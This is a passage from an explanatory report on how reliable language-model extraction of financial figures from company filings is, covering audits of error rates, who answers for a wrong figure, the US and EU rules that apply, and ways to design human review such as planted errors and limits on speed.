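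Gun calculated the same kind of range for the share of risk-factor sections in which at least one model recorded a current or past shock. When Gun counted only sections where all four models' responses were accepted, the range was 65.3% to 90.3% under the all-or-nothing rule and 86.3% to 87.9% when each list was treated separately. These ranges describe what the models recorded, which may be wrong.

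Responses were also more likely to be rejected for longer sections, which have more quotations that can fail, and for older filings. Among sections with substantial text, the share that passed for all four models rose from 48% in 2000 to 85% in 2025. If a researcher recorded rejected responses as zeros, shocks would appear to become more common over time partly because the software rejected fewer responses.

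Gun then varied two other choices using 8,987 filings for which all the responses had passed. One was whether to count shocks only from the risk factors or also from the business description and management's discussion. The other was whether to count only events on a list of 42, such as the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, or also events given a catch-all label for other economic events.

In the risk factors of a Unified Western Grocers filing, one model found only a catch-all event. In management's discussion, it found a $1.3 million expense related to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US accounting law on the list. The filing therefore has no shock if only listed events in the risk factors count, but it has one if catch-all events or management's discussion also count.

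For one model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, the results were:

| Sections | Events counted | Filings flagged | Difference in distress, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors only | Listed | 33.7% | −2.96 |
| All three | Listed | 45.6% | −2.06 |
| Risk factors only | Listed and catch-all | 69.0% | +0.02 |
| All three | Listed and catch-all | 89.4% | +5.28 |

The last column comes from a regression on the 8,864 filings with an industry code. It compares how often filings flagged as mentioning a shock and unflagged filings show signs of financial distress, such as a covenant breach, after allowing for year, industry and the length of the risk factors. Flagged filings show distress less often than unflagged ones under the narrowest rule, but more often under the widest. The difference also changed sign for the other three models, but the change was large enough to distinguish from chance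 only for Gemma 4 26B and the larger Gemma model.

The catch-all label explains much of the reversal. Under the widest rule, only 948 filings have no flag, and 10.3% of them show distress, compared with 13.7% of filings with a listed event and 17.6% of those with only a catch-all event. Some catch-all events were probably the company's own problems, such as a loss or a delisting notice, which would naturally accompany distress. When Gun removed catch-all records that mentioned words such as "default" or "bankruptcy", left out filings with almost no risk-factor text and allowed for the length of all three sections, the change was no longer distinguishable from chance.

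Checking records one by one would not have shown which of the four rules to use. A person can confirm that a catch-all event is in the filing, but whoever asks the question has to decide whether the event should count.

### The audit by model judges

Gun also had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol judge whether 700 records were right, without telling the models which rule had admitted each one. A record passed if its quotation supported the event, the event affected the wider economy or a whole sector, the label was correct, and the filing described an effect that had already happened.

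After weighting, only 25% to 44% of the records passed, depending on the judge and the group. The criteria were stricter than the instructions the original models had received, but this explains little of the low pass rate. Claude reread 448 records it had failed, using only the original instructions, and still failed 381. Under those instructions, about 45% of the records were right.

Records that the all-or-nothing rule rejected were about as good as those it accepted, although the samples were too small to rule out a moderate difference. Catch-all records passed less often than listed ones in every group, so some of the additional shocks found with the wider rules came from weaker records.

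The audit has serious limits. The main one is that Gun did not validate the judges against people on this task. Both judges rejected all 90 records in which Gun had planted errors, but those errors were clear-cut. On real records the judges gave the same verdict 86% of the time, but agreement between models does not reveal mistakes they share. Gun also had both judges reread 60 records that Claude had accepted twice. Claude accepted 57 of them again, and GPT-6.2 Sol accepted 42.

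Checking existing records also can't show what the models missed. For 70 records that Claude accepted, Gun counted how often each of the other models found the same event in the same text. The share ranged from 48% for Nvidia's Nemotron to 87% for the larger Gemma model. Stronger models would probably do better on both measures, but neither 34% nor 89% is a safe estimate of the share of companies in this database that mention a shock. A corrected estimate would need human labels for a random sample of filings, using a definition the researcher chose beforehand.

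### Conditions for skipping full review

Whether a team can skip full review depends on how it will use the database, how serious an error would be, the error rate it has measured, and whether the models and filings will stay the same.

**Use.** Each kind of question needs a different check:

| Question | What to check |
|---|---|
| What does a typical company owe? | A random sample from each group, then use the median |
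| What share of companies disclose a covenant? | A random sample of filings read in full, then correct the share |
| What do all the companies owe in total? | Every very large value, and a random sample of the rest, including companies with no record |
| Which companies owe more than $400 million? | Every company on the list, those just below the limit, and a sample of the others |
| How much can Halden still borrow? | Halden's records and the filing itself |

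A general accuracy score can't replace these checks. SLIDERS, for example, scored 55.2% on FinQ100, but that figure is an average over 25 questions and doesn't show how reliable a particular answer is.

Whether every record needs checking depends partly on how much harm an error could do. Suppose a check costs $2, 1% of records are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. Checking 1,000 records then costs $2,000 and catches eight errors, or $250 per error. If a wrong record only leads an analyst to waste time on an unsuitable company, sampling is enough. If it could lead a bank to make a bad loan, $250 is small compared with the possible loss. A bank can use the same database for both purposes if it checks every record behind its loans and samples the rest.

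The team should decide what error rate it can accept before it draws a sample. It should then compare that rate with the upper confidence limit of the measured rate, not with the estimate. If it can accept 1%, three errors in 300 records are too many, because the true rate could be 2.6%. The measured rate must apply to the fields and filings in the query and include omissions. The team should also state which acceptance, section and label rules it used.

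An error rate describes only the records from which the sample was drawn. Egami and colleagues assume that all the documents are available when people choose the sample, so their correction doesn't extend to next quarter's filings. Rerunning a model on the same filings can also change the results. When Gun reran one model in the covenant study with identical settings, its answer changed for 2.8% of a random sample of 500 filings.

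After a change to the model, prompt or schema, the team can compare the new output with values that people have already checked, as long as the field's definition hasn't changed and nobody used those values to tune the prompt. This takes almost no extra work for filings that people have read in full. A sample of individual records is less useful because the new run may add records that were not in the database when the team drew the sample. New filings always need new checks, and more of them when a form or an accounting rule has changed.

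## Who answers for the figures, and how oversight is designed

A team that releases a database with known errors has decided those errors are acceptable, and somebody has to answer for that decision if a wrong figure causes harm. Usually a reviewer approves individual records, an owner releases the database, and a signer puts their name to a report or decision based on it, though in a small firm one person may do all three jobs.

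### One wrong figure and three people

Suppose the schema describes a field only as "borrowing", and the model fills it with the $1.0 billion credit limit of Halden Tools, the invented company from the earlier sections. Halden had actually drawn $412.5 million.

A reviewer finds $1.0 billion in the filing, checks that the company and year are right, and approves the record. Another reviewer might have asked whether "borrowing" meant the borrowing limit or the outstanding balance, but this one did not write the definition and cannot change it.

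The owner releases the database after seeing that a test of 300 random records found one error, but never sees Halden's record. Few of the 300 records came from debt notes, which make up a small part of the data. The owner could have sampled the debt notes separately, or defined the field as "amount drawn at the balance date".

A credit officer at a bank then considers lending Halden $50 million. Halden can still draw $587.5 million on its credit line, but the database shows $1.0 billion drawn. The officer knows the limit is $1.0 billion, so the line seems to be used up. The officer turns the company down without opening the 10-K, where they could have found the mistake in a few minutes.

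A fair division of responsibility would follow what each person could see and change:

| Person | Should answer for |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | Whether each approved record matches the filing, under the definition provided |
| Owner | The definitions, the review rule, the measured error rate, the release and later corrections |
| Signer | Whether the database is reliable enough for this use, and whether someone checked the figures that decided the matter |

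Under this division, the owner bears most of the responsibility for Halden's record, because the vague definition could have misled any reviewer. The credit officer bears the rest. The reviewer would be at fault if they had approved last year's balance under this year's date, since the column heading was on the screen.

### What the rules require

None of the six main sets of rules that bear on such a database specifies an acceptable error rate for figures extracted from filings. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers companies' own reports. Their auditors follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), including *AS 1105* on audit evidence. The rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) cover US brokerage firms. For banks, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). BCBS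 239, a set of international principles on risk data, also applies to banks. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight.

| Rules | Whom they bind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Companies that report to the SEC, and their chief executives and finance chiefs | In force |
| AS 1105 | Auditors of those companies | In force, with new amendments for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 |
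| FINRA's supervision rule | Brokerage firms | In force |
| US model risk guidance | Nobody strictly; it is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets | Current since April 2026, but not enforceable |
| BCBS 239 | The largest banks, through their national supervisors | Current since 2013 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk AI systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit assessment |

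**Companies and their auditors.** Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer certify in each annual and quarterly report that, as far as they know, it contains no materially untrue statement. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the auditor also gives an opinion on those controls. Halden's executives therefore answer for the company's 10-K, which was correct, but not for how its figures are recorded in a bank's database.

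The Act applies to extraction only when the extracted figures are used to prepare a company's own accounts. Suppose Corrin Mills, another invented company, owns part of an unlisted toolmaker and estimates the toolmaker's value by comparing its debt with that of listed rivals. If a model extracts the rivals' debts from their filings, a wrong figure for Halden could change Corrin's balance sheet, so Corrin's internal controls should cover the extraction. An analyst who uses the same database to pick shares has no such duty under the Act.

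Corrin's auditor would also have to examine the database. When a company produces information used as audit evidence, AS 1105 requires the auditor to test the accuracy and completeness of that information, or the controls over them. Testing completeness means looking for omissions. Under the standard, a digitised document is only as reliable as the controls over its conversion.

A new paragraph, .10A, covers electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company processed or modified it, and then test the information or the controls. The PCAOB's examples are cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders. Filings from other companies also come from outside, but a table that Corrin's model extracts from them probably counts as Corrin's own product. Either way, the auditor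 has to look at the extraction step. According to the PCAOB, the amendments apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so they first apply to the 2026 audit for companies whose fiscal year is the calendar year.

The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) softened the new paragraph by letting auditors skip the separate test if they conclude there is no more than a remote possibility that changes have made the information unreliable. An auditor could hardly conclude that about a pipeline known to get several percent of its values wrong.

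Two general principles in AS 1105 also apply well to extracted data, even outside an audit. The first is that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, which is a good reason not to rely on agreement between four models that read the same passages. The second is that an auditor who tests items because they look suspicious can't project the results to the whole population. Similarly, the error rate among flagged records doesn't describe the unflagged ones.

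FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists "Summarization and Information Extraction" as its members' most common use of generative AI in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system, whatever technology the firm uses. For generative AI, FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people check regularly for errors. It also suggests that firms assess how their vendors use generative AI.

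These suggestions create no new duties. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Reminds Members of Regulatory Obligations When Using Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that an earlier FINRA notice likewise neither created requirements nor relieved firms of existing ones. Rule 3110 concerns the supervisory system, so one wrong figure would probably not violate the rule, but extracting thousands of figures for clients without any checks might.

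FINRA published its report for 2027 on 7 December 2026. A quarter of member firms have now reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). For AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, FINRA suggests narrow access to other systems, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut them down. An extraction pipeline that also corrects its own records would count as such an agent.

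The US model risk guidance for banks, which replaced a 2011 version, explicitly excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that extracts figures. It can still cover other models that use those figures or help check them. A credit model that takes Halden's debt as an input is within scope, and the guidance lists input quality among the risks. A small classifier that picks records for review may also be within scope, because the guidance includes AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

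The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticize banks for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for generative AI. In the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, announced that the agencies would soon ask banks about their use of AI, including generative AI.

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from around the world, wrote BCBS 239 after the 2008 financial crisis, when many banks could not add up their exposures quickly. Under its principles, banks should keep accurate and complete risk data, reconcile it with their sources and use a common dictionary of terms. The principles would apply to extracted figures that feed a bank's risk reports. The dictionary would clarify a field described only as "borrowing". The Committee reported in 2023 that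 only two of 31 large banks fully followed all the principles.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design a high-risk AI system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals but not of companies, so a database of company filings would normally fall outside the list. The Act's introductory text also gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow task that may not count as high-risk. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

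An independent firm that sells an extracted database to investors may fall outside all six sets of rules. General law on fraud and negligence still applies to it, and its contracts may decide who bears the loss. Such contracts often disclaim responsibility for accuracy. Under AS 1105, auditors should consider how such a disclaimer affects the reliability of the evidence, and other buyers would be wise to do the same.

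### Errors that reached clients and boards

There seem to be no published cases in which an investor's loss was traced to a language model misreading a filing. This is only weak evidence that such losses are rare, because tracing one would require a stored record of where the figure came from, and a firm that found one would have little reason to publicise it.

In February 2024, human error led the ride-hailing company Lyft to announce that it expected a measure of its profit margin to grow by 500 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) instead of 50. Lyft's shares rose by more than 60% in after-hours trading before the finance chief corrected the figure on a call with analysts. The chief executive, David Risher, publicly took the blame. A reviewer who checked a database entry of 500 against the announcement would have approved it, because the two matched. Comparing the figure with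 earlier years might have raised doubts.

Surveys suggest that AI errors of some kind get past review fairly often. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports a survey by Macabacus, which sells software for financial models and presentations. In it, 62% of respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The headline overstates this result, because the 62% is a share of respondents rather than firms, includes errors that reached only internal decision-makers, and reflects what respondents believed rather than confirmed errors.

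Many respondents were guessing. Randall writes that "of the 62 percent", 46 percent chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". That could mean 46% of all respondents, which would leave 16% who had a definite error in mind, or 46% of the 62%, which would leave about a third of all respondents. Macabacus surveyed its own 75,000 users, but Randall doesn't say how many replied.

The survey also found that junior staff were more likely than senior staff to say that AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations (43% of analysts and associates, compared with 29% of vice presidents and directors). Only 23% of firms had a full set of safeguards, which Macabacus defined as approved tools, accuracy checks, brand rules and a structured review process. Macabacus benefits commercially from demand for such safeguards.

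Gaetano (2026), in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, reports on another survey, in which 26% of executives said that internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company. Audit findings are firmer evidence than suspicion, but they leave out errors the audits missed. Neither survey reports figures extracted from filings separately from other AI output, or measures what share of figures was wrong.

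### When the reviewer takes the blame

A person put in charge of checking cannot necessarily prevent the errors. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

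A reviewer of financial records could easily end up in this position. If the firm expects 200 approvals an hour, the reviewer has 18 seconds for each record, which is not enough time to open the filing and find the definition of a term. Yet the change log will show the reviewer's name next to every mistake.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe and letting the agency that chose it avoid responsibility. Green argues that agencies should instead have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it.

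One reply is that checking a figure against a filing is easier than the oversight in many of Green's cases, because the reviewer can look up the answer. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend can't do that. In the emissions experiment described earlier, people with no special training caught most of the wrong digits and wrong years.

This reply works for visible errors such as a wrong column. It works badly for errors of definition, most of which the same people missed, and hardly at all for omissions. The objection is right about these last two kinds of error, and the owner should answer for them.

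Another reply is that removing reviewers would leave more errors in the database. Elish and Green would probably agree, since they object to relying on a reviewer in place of better design. Green's demand for evidence is also easier to meet here than in a court, because a firm can measure how many errors its reviewers catch and change how they work if the result is poor.

### Designs that make approval mean something

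The log should name one person who approved each record and one who approved each release. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested how accountability affected students using an imperfect automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those who expected to justify their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer errors caused by trusting the aid too much. The benefit for financial records is uncertain, because the task was very different from reading filings and the bonus for accuracy in the emissions experiment had no clear effect.

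Naming the reviewer is fair only if the reviewer can also decline to judge a record. The screen should offer "cannot tell" as an answer, which sends the record to someone with more expertise or to whoever wrote the definition. For Halden, the owner would have learned from a few such answers about "borrowing" that the field description was too vague.

The database should keep a copy of what the reviewer saw: the page, the highlighted words, the field's definition at the time and the model's suggestion. If someone later finds the $1.0 billion error, the copy will show that the definition was vague, which clears the reviewer. If the error was last year's balance, the copy will show that the column heading was visible. No trial seems to have tested whether such copies reduce errors, but auditors have long kept similar records. PCAOB standards require enough documentation for an experienced auditor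 with no connection to the job to understand the work and see who did it and who reviewed it.

**Reviewers should be separate from builders.** Someone who spent a month writing the prompt has a reason to find that it works. The US bank guidance recommends "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to have it changed. It also notes that a validation's quality depends on its rigour rather than on the organisation chart, so a separate department that only reruns the builder's tests would add little.

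JPMorgan Chase's loss of about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012 shows why reviewers' standing matters. The bank's own investigation, published in 2013, found that a new model for measuring the risk relied on staff copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. One formula also divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. A separate review group had approved the model. The investigators found some evidence that the group had hurried under pressure from the unit that wanted to use the model, and that it may have been more willing to overlook flaws as a result.

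Giving a review group the power to stop a database's release is easy to justify, because without it an owner with a deadline can ignore a bad test result. However, no experiment seems to have tested this power, and a single case can't prove that a stronger review group would have prevented the loss. The team should write down the conditions for release beforehand, for example that the upper confidence limit of the error rate for debt notes must be below 2%. If that test fails, the owner can still release the other tables and withhold the debt figures. Anyone who overrules a stop should have to sign for it and give a reason.

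**Planted errors.** Planted records, which measure how many errors reviewers catch, can also show how many real errors they have missed. Suppose the queue has 1,500 real records, and the owner adds 50 wrong ones. If the reviewers catch 40 of the 50, their catch rate is about 80%. If they also correct 360 real errors, the estimated number of real errors in the queue is:

360 / 0.8 = 450

Suppose a database's owner plants 50 records with known errors before review, and the reviewers catch 40 of them along with 360 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same 80% rate, they have missed about 90. Software engineers have used this method, called error seeding, since the 1970s to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. The estimate is rough with only 50 planted records. The true catch rate could be between 66% and 90%, so the reviewers could have missed between about 40 and 180 errors.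 Some types of error are harder to notice than others, so the owner should calculate a separate catch rate for each type.

Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. Planting errors may also help reviewers catch rare ones. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that people in a simulated baggage search missed fewer rare targets after short bursts in which targets were common and they received feedback on each answer. A financial firm could start each shift with 20 practice records, half of them wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this on filings.

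Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted errors, but not which records contain them. They should also see their own results. If a whole team misses the same planted error, the cause is more likely to be the screen or the definition than the reviewers, and punishing the reviewers would recreate the problem that Elish describes.

**Second review for fields where mistakes are expensive.** Having a second person check every record would double the work, so the owner should reserve second review for fields where a mistake would be expensive. AS 1105 similarly suggests that an auditor might test every item if there are only a few large ones. For Halden's lender, the drawn balance and the covenant limits matter most, while the company's headquarters city hardly matters. The second person can usually check the first person's work, and extract the value independently only where definitions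 are difficult.

**Limits on speed.** The best evidence that rushing increases errors comes from radiology. In a 2015 pilot study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five radiologists read CT scans at their normal speed and again at about twice that speed. The share of scans with major errors rose from 10% to about 27%. The sample was small, and reading CT scans is very different from checking debt notes, so the study doesn't show how many records a reviewer can safely check per hour. A firm can find out by comparing catch rates for planted errors at different speeds. It should also avoid paying reviewers by the record.

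**Notice after a correction.** Correcting Halden's balance in the database does not reverse the bank's refusal of the loan. Everyone whose query used the old value should receive an alert with both amounts, the date of the change and a link to the filing. Posting the correction in the database and waiting for users to notice is unlikely to work. *Continued Use of Retracted Papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) found that when biomedical articles cited research after its retraction, only about 5% of the citations mentioned the retraction, even though journals publish retraction notices.

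A direct message should reach more users than a public notice, though no study seems to have tested this for financial data. The message also needs to go to a named person who can reopen the decision. In Halden's case that is the credit officer, who should reply that the bank has reconsidered the loan or explain why the correction makes no difference.
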